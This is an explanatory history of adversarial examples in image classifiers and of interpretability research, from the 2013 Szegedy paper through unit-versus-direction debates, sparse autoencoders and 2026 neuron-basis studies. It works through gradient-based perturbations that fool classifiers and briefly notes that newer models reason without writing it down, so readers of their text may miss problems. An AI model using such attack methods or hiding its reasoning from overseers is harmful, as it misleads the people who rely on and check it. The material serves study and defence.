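# How adversarial examples were discovered: from probing neural network units to a field of AI safety research

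## Image classifiers, hidden units and the state of the field around 2012

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the original sense of the term, the alteration is so slight that a person hardly notices it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could make a well-trained network give any answer they liked about a photograph by changing its pixels almost imperceptibly. They also reported that single artificial neurons inside such networks looked no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons.

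Both findings concern image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label such as "ostrich" or "7".

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 brightness values. The file stores these as values from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so one of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The list is a vector, written x, and represents a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Two images are close together in this space when their values are similar at each pixel, so two photographs of the same cup from different sides may be far apart.

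A neural network passes this vector through a series of layers of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The layers between the pixels and the final answer are called hidden layers. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every activation from the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer applies one small filter across the whole image.

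The activations of all units in a layer, written as a list, form the activation vector φ(x). One can read this vector one unit at a time or along a direction, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the activation of the first unit. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two and gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single unit is thus a direction with only one nonzero weight. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to respond to, such as a curved stroke or a dog's ear. Whether features correspond to units or to directions is an open question at this point.

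The last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how bad the answer is, and for classifiers it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

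### Two uses of the gradient

A gradient lists how fast the loss (or a class score) changes with each number that one might adjust. The backpropagation algorithm computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers. How the rates are used depends on which numbers one is willing to adjust.

Take a toy classifier for images of two pixels, with two classes, A and B. Its weights are 2 and −3 and its bias is 0.2. A positive score s means A, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is softmax for two classes. On the image x = (0.6, 0.4) the score is

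2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2,

so the probability of A is 0.55. If A is the right answer, the loss is 0.598.

Training changes the weights and keeps the image fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (0.55 − 1) times the pixel values, or (−0.27, −0.18). Both entries are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. With a step size of 0.5, they become 2.135 and −2.91, and the loss on this image falls to 0.547. Real training repeats such steps over a large collection of labelled images, going through the collection many times.

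If the weights stay fixed at 2 and −3 and the pixels vary instead, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (0.55 − 1) times the weights, or (−0.90, 1.35). Lowering the first pixel and raising the second therefore increases the loss. Adding the perturbation r = (−0.03, 0.04) gives the image (0.57, 0.44), which lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises the loss to 0.683. The classifier still labels the image A, but only narrowly.

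In the same month as the 2013 paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the input gradient to interpret a trained classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Starting from a blank image, they changed the pixels step by step to raise the score of one class, producing a picture of what the network associated with that class. They noted that this procedure resembles training, since it uses the same backward pass, but changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. They also computed the input gradient of the class score at a given photograph and used its largest entries to map the pixels that mattered most. For a linear classifier like the toy one above, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the input gradient gives that function's weights.

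### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, and two norms recur throughout the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. For r = (−0.03, 0.04) it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04.

The L2 and L∞ measures differ little on two pixels but can differ greatly on a digit image of 784 pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under both measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 has a similar L2 size, 1.12, but an L∞ size of only 0.04. Szegedy and colleagues report a variant of L2 that divides the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root. On that scale, the even shift measures 0.04 and the single-pixel change about 0.036.

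Neither norm matches how similar two images look to a person. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper and coined the term "adversarial example", illustrates this with handwritten digits in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018). The L2 distance between a certain 4 and a certain 9 is 2.83, while the distance between the 4 and a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel is 4.8. The two images of the same digit are therefore further apart than the two images of different digits. L∞ reverses the order, because the 4 is 1.0 from the 9 and only 0.3 from its noisy copy.

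### The three test beds of the 2013 paper

MNIST, the smallest of the three datasets, contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits came from two older collections, one written by US Census Bureau employees and the other by high school students. The students' digits were much harder to read and had previously served only as the test set. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recounts that the makers of MNIST mixed the two groups so that training and test digits would resemble each other. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks on MNIST. The best of those without hidden units misclassified 7.4% of the test digits. Networks with two fully connected hidden layers of 100 or 200 units misclassified about 1.6%. Another network, which used an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input)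 as a first stage, misclassified 1.9%. These results were modest for the time, when the best systems had error rates below 0.3%. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) puts the human error rate at roughly 0.2%.

The second test bed was a network trained on ImageNet, a database of millions of photographs collected from the web and labelled by paid workers. From 2010 the database's creators ran an annual contest on a part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, 118 of the classes are breeds of dog. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, 650,000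 units and 60 million adjustable parameters. It works on raw colour values, and its last hidden layer has 4,096 units. The contest counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a system's five best guesses. By that measure, a single network of this design had an error of 18.2%, and an average over seven related networks won the 2012 contest with 15.3%. The runner-up, which used features designed by people, had 26.2%.

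Szegedy and colleagues called the third network "QuocNet", after Quoc Le, who had led the work on it at Google and Stanford. Unlike the other two, it learned without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame of 200 by 200 pixels from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion parameters on 1,000 machines for three days. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from its activations while keeping most of those activations low. Le and colleagues then tested single units on 37,000 labelled images and found one whose activation separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units detected cats and human bodies, though less accurately. The press focused on the cat unit. Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human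 Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated a remark by Jeff Dean, one of the Google engineers: "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Because QuocNet had no classes to confuse, Szegedy and colleagues trained a simple car detector on its last layer and tried to fool that.

### Testing on held-out images

All these error rates come from one procedure. Researchers divide a collection of labelled images in two, train on one part, and measure errors on the other, which the network has never encountered. The measured error on n held-out images is an average,

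(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer on image xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the error that the network would make on average over all the images that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list what has to hold for the first number to estimate the second. The network must be independent of the test images, which rules out training on them. The test images must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, the one over which the average runs. And there must be enough of them. On MNIST, Yadav and Bottou calculate, a measured error of 1% on 10,000 digits comes with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way.

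In practice, the training images come from that distribution too, because both sets are taken from the same collection. The makers of MNIST mixed their writers so that the two sets would share a distribution. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the organisers of the ImageNet contest closely followed the original dataset's collection process when gathering their test images. This common source makes a considerable difference to test scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when other researchers later collected new test images by imitating the ImageNet procedure, the well-known networks did 11 to 14% worse on them, although their ranking stayed the same.

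Strictly, then, a low test error supports only a claim about further images from the same source. Around 2012 people readily took it to show more. A network cannot have memorised pictures it was not trained on, so it must have learned something that the old and new pictures of a leopard share. AlexNet gave some direct evidence of this. Krizhevsky and colleagues took test photographs and looked for the training photographs with the nearest activation vectors in the last hidden layer. A photograph of a dog returned other dogs, and one of an elephant returned other elephants, in a variety of poses, though the pictures were generally not close to one another in pixel values. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, they recall that most vision researchers had assumed no network could learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone. That made AlexNet's success seem to reflect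 more than a peculiarity of the test.

Neural networks were also approaching or exceeding human accuracy on some benchmarks. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported the first near-human result on MNIST and a system that beat people at recognising traffic signs by a factor of two. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared the best network of that year with a person who had practised on the 1,000 classes. The network's error was 6.8% and the person's was 5.1%, while a second annotator's error was 12.0% on a smaller sample. Goodfellow cautions that such benchmarks suit machines better than people, since few people can name a dhole, an Asian wild dog that is one of the 1,000 classes.

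Given scores like these, Szegedy and colleagues could write that one would expect a network that does well on new images to withstand tiny changes to them. According to Goodfellow, few machine-learning researchers looked for surprising mistakes before about 2013, because classifiers still got so many ordinary test images wrong that one more error was unremarkable.

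## What single units represent: the experiment that opened the 2013 paper

In the early 1950s, neuroscientists began to find nerve cells that respond to one kind of stimulus, such as a dot on a contrasting background or, a little later, a line at a particular angle. These recordings led to the view that each cell in the visual system represents one meaningful feature, with edges at the early stages and whole hands or faces at the last. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces this view through seven decades of neuroscience and into the design of convolutional networks.

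People who wanted to know what a trained network had learned treated its units in the same way. They ran a large collection of images through the network, recorded one unit's activation on each, and compared the images with the highest values. If those images all showed a bicycle wheel, they concluded that the unit represented bicycle wheels. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2009) also computed artificial inputs that maximized a unit's activation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2009) measured whether a unit still responded when the input that activated it most was shifted or rotated. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013) added a way to trace a high activation back to the pixels that caused it. Erhan, Goodfellow and Fergus later co-wrote the 2013 paper, so its criticism came partly from people who had used the method.

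A layer with n units has n unit directions e₁, …, eₙ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. These form the natural basis of the activation space. Anyone who inspects units one by one assumes that these n directions are better places to look for meaning than the infinitely many others.

### The random-direction test

Szegedy and colleagues first wrote the usual practice as a formula. Take a set I of images that the network has not trained on, and find the image

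x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, with x in I.

The angle brackets stand for reading φ(x) along a direction, so ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is simply the activation of unit i. The formula picks the image on which that activation is highest, and the runners-up fill out the row. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v,

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩,

and collected the top images for that.

The two searches can return different images. Suppose a layer has two units, and three images produce the activation vectors (5, 0), (4, 3) and (1, 5). The first unit responds most to the first image, then the second. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the values are 3, 4.8 and 4.6, so the second and third images rank highest. If individual units carry the meaning, the first and second images should have something in common, while the second and third should look unrelated.

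On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues used the test digits as I and printed a few rows for single units and a few for random directions. One unit's row mixes 0s, 5s and 6s and is captioned "lower round stroke". Another is captioned as either an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. The rows for random directions look much the same. One consists almost entirely of 2s and is captioned as sensitive to a "lower left loop", and another also has an "or" in its caption. The team repeated the comparison on AlexNet, with the ImageNet validation images as I, and again found that both kinds of row seemed to have a theme.

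They concluded from this that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them, and that the meaning is in the whole space of activations. If so, examining single units reveals no more about what a network has learned than examining random combinations of them.

For support they pointed to word vectors. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had trained a model to represent each word as a list of numbers and found that directions in the resulting space encode relations and analogies between words. The individual numbers mean nothing in particular. Rotating the whole space changes every number but preserves the relations, because they depend only on lengths and angles. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the hidden layers of an image classifier are similar.

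### Judging rows by eye

The evidence for this is weak. Szegedy and colleagues don't report how many units and directions they looked at or measure how similar the images in each row are. They also don't mention having anyone judge the rows without knowing which came from units. Even with these checks, a handful of rows would be too few to show a moderate difference between units and directions.

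Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic problem in slides for a reading group in November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. People are very good at finding themes in things that have none. Shalizi cited an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson in which people shown random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service", and asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection of images of the same size. Shalizi counted this as a weakness of both the older unit-naming work and the critique, since both rely on people looking for a theme in a set of images.

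The missing control would probably not have removed the effect. Ten digits drawn at random from MNIST will hardly ever be nearly all 2s, so the random directions did pick out images that belong together. One explanation is that images that score highest along any one direction tend to have similar activation vectors, and in AlexNet such images tend to show similar things, as the nearest-neighbour searches by AlexNet's makers had found. Random directions would then produce rows of related images whether or not the units were special. At Shalizi's talk another statistician, Ryan Tibshirani, suggested that the unit directions might be more "prototypical" than random ones, a difference of degree that readers would miss if they only glanced at a few rows.

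Later researchers ran the controlled version for units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two photographs strongly activates a given part of a network. In some trials the participants could refer to other photographs that activate it, in others to synthetic images made for the purpose, and in a baseline condition they had no reference images. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which reviews this line of work, people do better than chance at the task, and real photographs help them more than synthetic images. The themes that people see in a unit's top images are therefore not pure invention. However, the task was easy, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The experiment also tested only units, so it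 does not show whether a random direction would have done as well.

### Counting concepts after a rotation

That comparison was not made until *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which scored units automatically instead of by eye. To do this, the researchers assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

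For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above it. They then compared these with the regions people had labelled as a concept, such as "lamp". The score is the intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. If a unit's marked regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 300 and the two overlap on 40, the union is 360 and the score is 0.11. They called a unit a detector for a concept if its score over the whole collection exceeded 0.04, a lenient cutoff, and kept only the highest-scoring concept for each unit. They measured how interpretable a layer is by the number of different concepts its units detected.

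As a check, they showed people the top image patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, human-written descriptions held up for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones.

They then quoted the 2013 conclusion as the default hypothesis and tested it on that layer. They used a random rotation Q to turn the activation vector φ(x) into Qφ(x). Each entry of the new vector is a random mixture of all 256 units, but lengths and angles don't change. If units are no better than random directions, the rotated layer should contain about as many concept detectors as the original, though for different concepts. The rotated layer contained 80% fewer. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and the loss grew with the angle.

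A rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the inverse of Q. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a network can also learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both.

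Zhou and colleagues print the top image patches for the best rotated directions next to those for the best units, and these pictures suggest how the 2013 comparison could have gone wrong. For some concepts, such as heads, the rotated direction's patches look highly consistent, yet its score over the whole collection is lower than the unit's. The top few images don't show how a direction behaves on the rest of the collection. Szegedy and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation before turning to perturbations.

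The rotation test is limited because it gives no score to a direction that responds consistently to something the collection has no label for. It also examined a convolutional layer, while the 2013 paper's claim was about high-level units and the "last feature layer", which is fully connected in AlexNet. Even so, an 80% drop is hard to reconcile with "no distinction", and I know of nothing in the 2013 paper's rows of images that outweighs it.

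The likely reason is the nonlinear function inside each unit. Suppose the totals arriving at two units are (2, −1). The function max(0, z) turns them into (2, 0). Rotating the totals by a quarter turn to (1, 2), applying the function, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead. The results differ because the function acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on where the axes lie, and training can favor features that line up with them. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this account by repeating the rotation test. Rotation again lowered the interpretability score in an ordinary ResNet-50, a deeper image network. It did not lower the score in a modified version without the nonlinear function at the layer under test, where far fewer concepts lined up with units even before rotation. Word vectors have no such function acting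 on their separate entries, so the analogy with Mikolov's work does not support Szegedy and colleagues' claim about single units.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

However, testing random directions is a poor substitute for testing all of them, because a layer might contain a few thousand meaningful directions that combine multiple units, and a random draw would almost never find one.

Researchers had a reason to suspect this. Many units respond to things that seem unrelated, and the best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. (Some researchers have also proposed it as a cause of adversarial examples.)

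Two units are enough to show how this works. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but three features can share it at angles of 120 degrees, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and max(0, z) sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. When the first two features occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, with much less interference, but anyone who inspects the units one at a time will still see mixtures of features.

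A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a second network, trained on the activation vectors of the first, and it rebuilds each vector as a sum

φ(x) ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

The directions d₁, …, dₘ are the same for every input, and m is usually much larger than the number of units. The amounts a₁, …, aₘ vary with the input and cannot be negative. The standard form of training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. If the method succeeds, a few directions account for each input, and a person can inspect each direction's top examples as Erhan and others had inspected those of units. QuocNet, which learned from video frames, had similarly been trained to keep most activations low.

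Klindt and colleagues looked for directions of this kind in a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They grouped the activation vectors of a 256-unit layer into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity of its top five images, using another network whose similarity scores agreed moderately well with people's judgements. The cluster directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. So some directions look more coherent than the units do, a fact that Network Dissection's random rotations could not have revealed. However, Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in untrained networks, which have learned no features, so some of the coherence must come from the images or the clustering.

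### The return to units in 2026

Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for studying large language models, the programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A serious weakness was that their reconstructions of a model's activations evidently left out information that mattered for its predictions. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the best available reconstruction usually made the predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

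In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped find the original examples of superposition, argued that the field had misread them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the mixtures in InceptionV1 come mainly from flaws in its design. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape that both have.

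The essay extends the claim to language models, where a unit's activation can be negative or positive. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of units interpretable in an earlier model. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models, tools and criteria, and Cammarata acknowledges that the newer figure depends on what counts as one job. Shalizi's worry that people supply the themes themselves also applies here. *Media Monitor* also reports the views of two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood.

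Stronger evidence came a month later, from a test of prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of units in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Units mattered mostly when they were strongly active. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their units for each piece of text, but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to read even if each unit is readable.

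Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One unit in a Llama model is active on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong. A network can evidently have readable units and still spread its knowledge across many of them.

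The 2013 claim that units are no better than random directions has therefore held up poorly wherever researchers have tested it in layers with a nonlinear function. The broader claim, that meaning belongs to the space, survives in a weaker form. Information can be spread over many units, and some meaningful directions may not match any single unit. Researchers still disagree about how many such directions there are, and the answer may differ between parts of one network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not among the units inside the layers. That would fit the rotation results, since no function acts on the entries of the residual stream one by one.

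Meanwhile the largest laboratories have made the question less central to their work. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, that progress on ambitious reverse-engineering had disappointed them and that they were turning to problems with measurable results. At OpenAI that month, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) still used sparse autoencoders to trace the causes of unwanted answers, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the choice between units and directions by training one language model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description.

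In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years, the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. Another is a growing need to find out why a model misbehaved after it has done so.

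## How the perturbations were found, 2011 to 2013

Szegedy and colleagues put their paper online on 21 December 2013. Its second finding, that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, was at least a year old by then, and probably two. Almost everything on record about the time between the discovery and the paper comes from accounts that two of the seven authors, Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, gave years later, and from people who repeated them.

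### Two years in a drawer

Szegedy is a mathematician who came to computer vision from chip design. According to TWIML AI's short profile *Christian Szegedy*, his earlier work included timing-driven placement, which means arranging the parts of a chip so that signals arrive on time. Such work consists largely of expressing a goal as a quantity and searching for the arrangement that maximizes or minimizes it. The perturbations came from the same general type of search, with pixels in place of chip components.

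In an interview for Scale AI, Szegedy said that he discovered the examples in 2011 and then left them "lying in my drawer" for more than a year, perhaps almost two. About a year before the published paper, he and his manager had planned one with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but Szegedy never wrote it, and the only reason he gave was laziness.

Then Wojciech Zaremba, who became the second author, proposed to Szegedy a paper on assorted "intriguing properties" of networks, with Szegedy's examples as one item among several. According to Szegedy, other contributors then dropped out because they thought their own material wasn't interesting enough, or for some similar reason, and the perturbations came to fill most of the paper. He said that if he had foreseen this, he would have written it with Zaremba alone, or by himself, and called it "Adversarial Examples".

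This partly explains why the paper combines two experiments that have little to do with each other, one on single units and one on perturbed images, under a title that names neither finding. If Szegedy remembers correctly, the perturbations had already been found when Zaremba proposed the paper, although the order of the abstract suggests that the work on units came first. Szegedy doesn't say when anyone ran the unit experiment.

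The only evidence for the 2011 date is Szegedy's memory. He gave the interview no later than April 2021, when the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk used clips from it in the episode *#50 Christian Szegedy* (2021), so he may have been recalling events from as much as a decade earlier. The best independent evidence is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, which Goodfellow describes as the first written record he has of Szegedy's work. The result therefore existed in 2012, and at least one person outside Google knew of it, but the e-mail doesn't establish whether the discovery was made in 2011 or early 2012.

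Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* implies a slightly later discovery, in 2012, because it dates the Google team's first paper to 2014, two years after the discovery. The discrepancy may only reflect how the years were counted. The paper went online at the end of 2013, two years after the end of 2011, but belongs to the 2014 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The magazine's explanation for the delay is harder to reconcile with Szegedy's. It reports, without attribution, that the team wanted to make sure the effect was real and not an anomaly. Both explanations could be true. The published paper does repeat the experiment on several networks, as one would to rule out an anomaly, but the team could have done that work in 2013, after Zaremba's proposal. Szegedy's explanation is somewhat preferable because it is less flattering and comes from the person responsible for the delay.

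Because of the delay, Szegedy lost a clear claim to priority. Battista Biggio and colleagues published a similar gradient-based attack earlier in 2013. But the delay may also have made readers more receptive to the result, because by late 2013 classifiers were good enough that mistaking a school bus for an ostrich needed an explanation.

### Turning one object into another

Szegedy told Scale AI when he found the examples, but not what he was trying to do at the time. The main source for that is Goodfellow, who told the story in his lectures. His slides for a guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), include one headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". He told the story again at Stanford on 30 May 2017, in a lecture with the same title (Goodfellow, 2017). In Goodfellow's account, Szegedy wanted to understand how a convolutional network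 that was good at classifying images worked. He took a picture of one object and changed the pixels step by step, following the input gradient, to raise the network's score for a different object. The network changed its answer, but the picture had hardly changed to a human eye, and the natural first thought was that the program had a bug.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, gives the fullest account of what Szegedy's team had expected. The team wanted to interpret and visualise what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its class. They expected to see large changes to the background or to the object's structure. One can imagine a ship losing its water and growing wings to become an aeroplane. Such changes would have shown which parts of a picture the network used to tell ships from aeroplanes.

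Biggio and Roli were not there and cite one of Goodfellow's talks for their account, so it doesn't independently confirm his. Goodfellow may not have been there either, since his written record begins with somebody else's e-mail. The story of the missing wings is plausible and nobody seems to have disputed it, but the published versions are second- or third-hand.

The retellings also differ on whether the first search was designed to find small changes. In Goodfellow's lecture version, Szegedy pushed the image towards another class and noticed afterwards how little it had changed. Biggio and Roli write that the team looked for minimal changes from the start, which is how the published experiment works. The result is more surprising in Goodfellow's version, because the pixels were free to change a lot, but the network's answer changed before they had moved far. In a search for minimal changes,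 the only surprise is that the smallest change found was too small to see.

In both accounts, "accidental" describes only the result. Szegedy deliberately searched for an image that the network would assign to a chosen class, and he found one. If Goodfellow is right about Szegedy's expectations, Szegedy was wrong about what such an image would look like.

The search that produced the original adversarial examples targeted the network's output, so it is also misleading to say that the discovery came from studying units. Goodfellow describes an optimisation that raises the probability of a specific class, and Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* describes a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. A search aimed at a hidden unit, like Dumitru Erhan's of 2009, would have had trouble exposing the problem.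 If a slightly altered photograph of a bus doubled the activation of some unit in the fourth layer, nobody could call the new value a mistake, because nobody knows what that unit *ought* to do on the altered photograph. But if the network classified the photograph as an ostrich, anyone could see that it was wrong.

The 2013 paper's best-known examples occur in AlexNet, which won its contest in 2012. If Szegedy found the effect in 2011, he found it in another network, which neither he nor Goodfellow identifies in these accounts. Goodfellow describes a network that was already good at classifying images, which fits 2012 or 2013 better than 2011, at least for photographs of everyday objects. Networks that could classify handwritten digits well had existed for years. Either the first examples came from a less accurate classifier than the lecture suggests, or the lecture combines a first observation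 in 2011 with the more striking demonstrations that followed AlexNet.

### Why similar searches did not reveal the effect

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman also adjusted pixels to raise a class score, in a paper on class visualisation released the same month as Szegedy's. A group at Google made the method famous in 2015 with images full of dogs and pagodas. Both groups produced pictures that people could recognise. This outcome was very different from that of Szegedy's search, although the mathematics is nearly the same.

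In *Inceptionism*, the Google group's account of its method, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe how to produce an image of a banana. They start with random noise and gradually change it towards whatever the network scores as a banana. "By itself, that doesn't work very well," they write, but it works if they also require the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

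A lecture handout by the computer scientist François Fleuret explains what goes wrong without that requirement. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, shows images that maximise a network's responses for "bathtub" and "lipstick". They consist of rapid variation from one pixel to the next, and Fleuret concedes that they look strange. The reason he gives is that the network learned only to tell classes apart. Training rewards it for separating real bathtubs from real lipsticks, and it puts no pressure on the score for images that resemble neither. An image that maximises the score therefore has no reason to be realistic. The remedy is to subtract a penalty h(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural, and to look for

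x* = arg max [f(x) − h(x)],

where f(x) is the class score. The gradient of the penalty then pulls against the gradient of the score at every step.

A very small example shows what the starting point and the penalty each contribute. Take again the classifier of two-pixel images with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.2, which answers A when its score is positive and B when it is negative. To visualise B, start from a blank image, (0, 0), and maximise the score for B minus a penalty on the size of the image:

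−(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2) − 5(x₁² + x₂²).

Simonyan and colleagues used a penalty of this form, the squared L2 norm times a constant. Setting the derivatives to zero gives x = (−0.2, 0.3) as the classifier's picture of a B, with the first pixel darker than blank and the second brighter.

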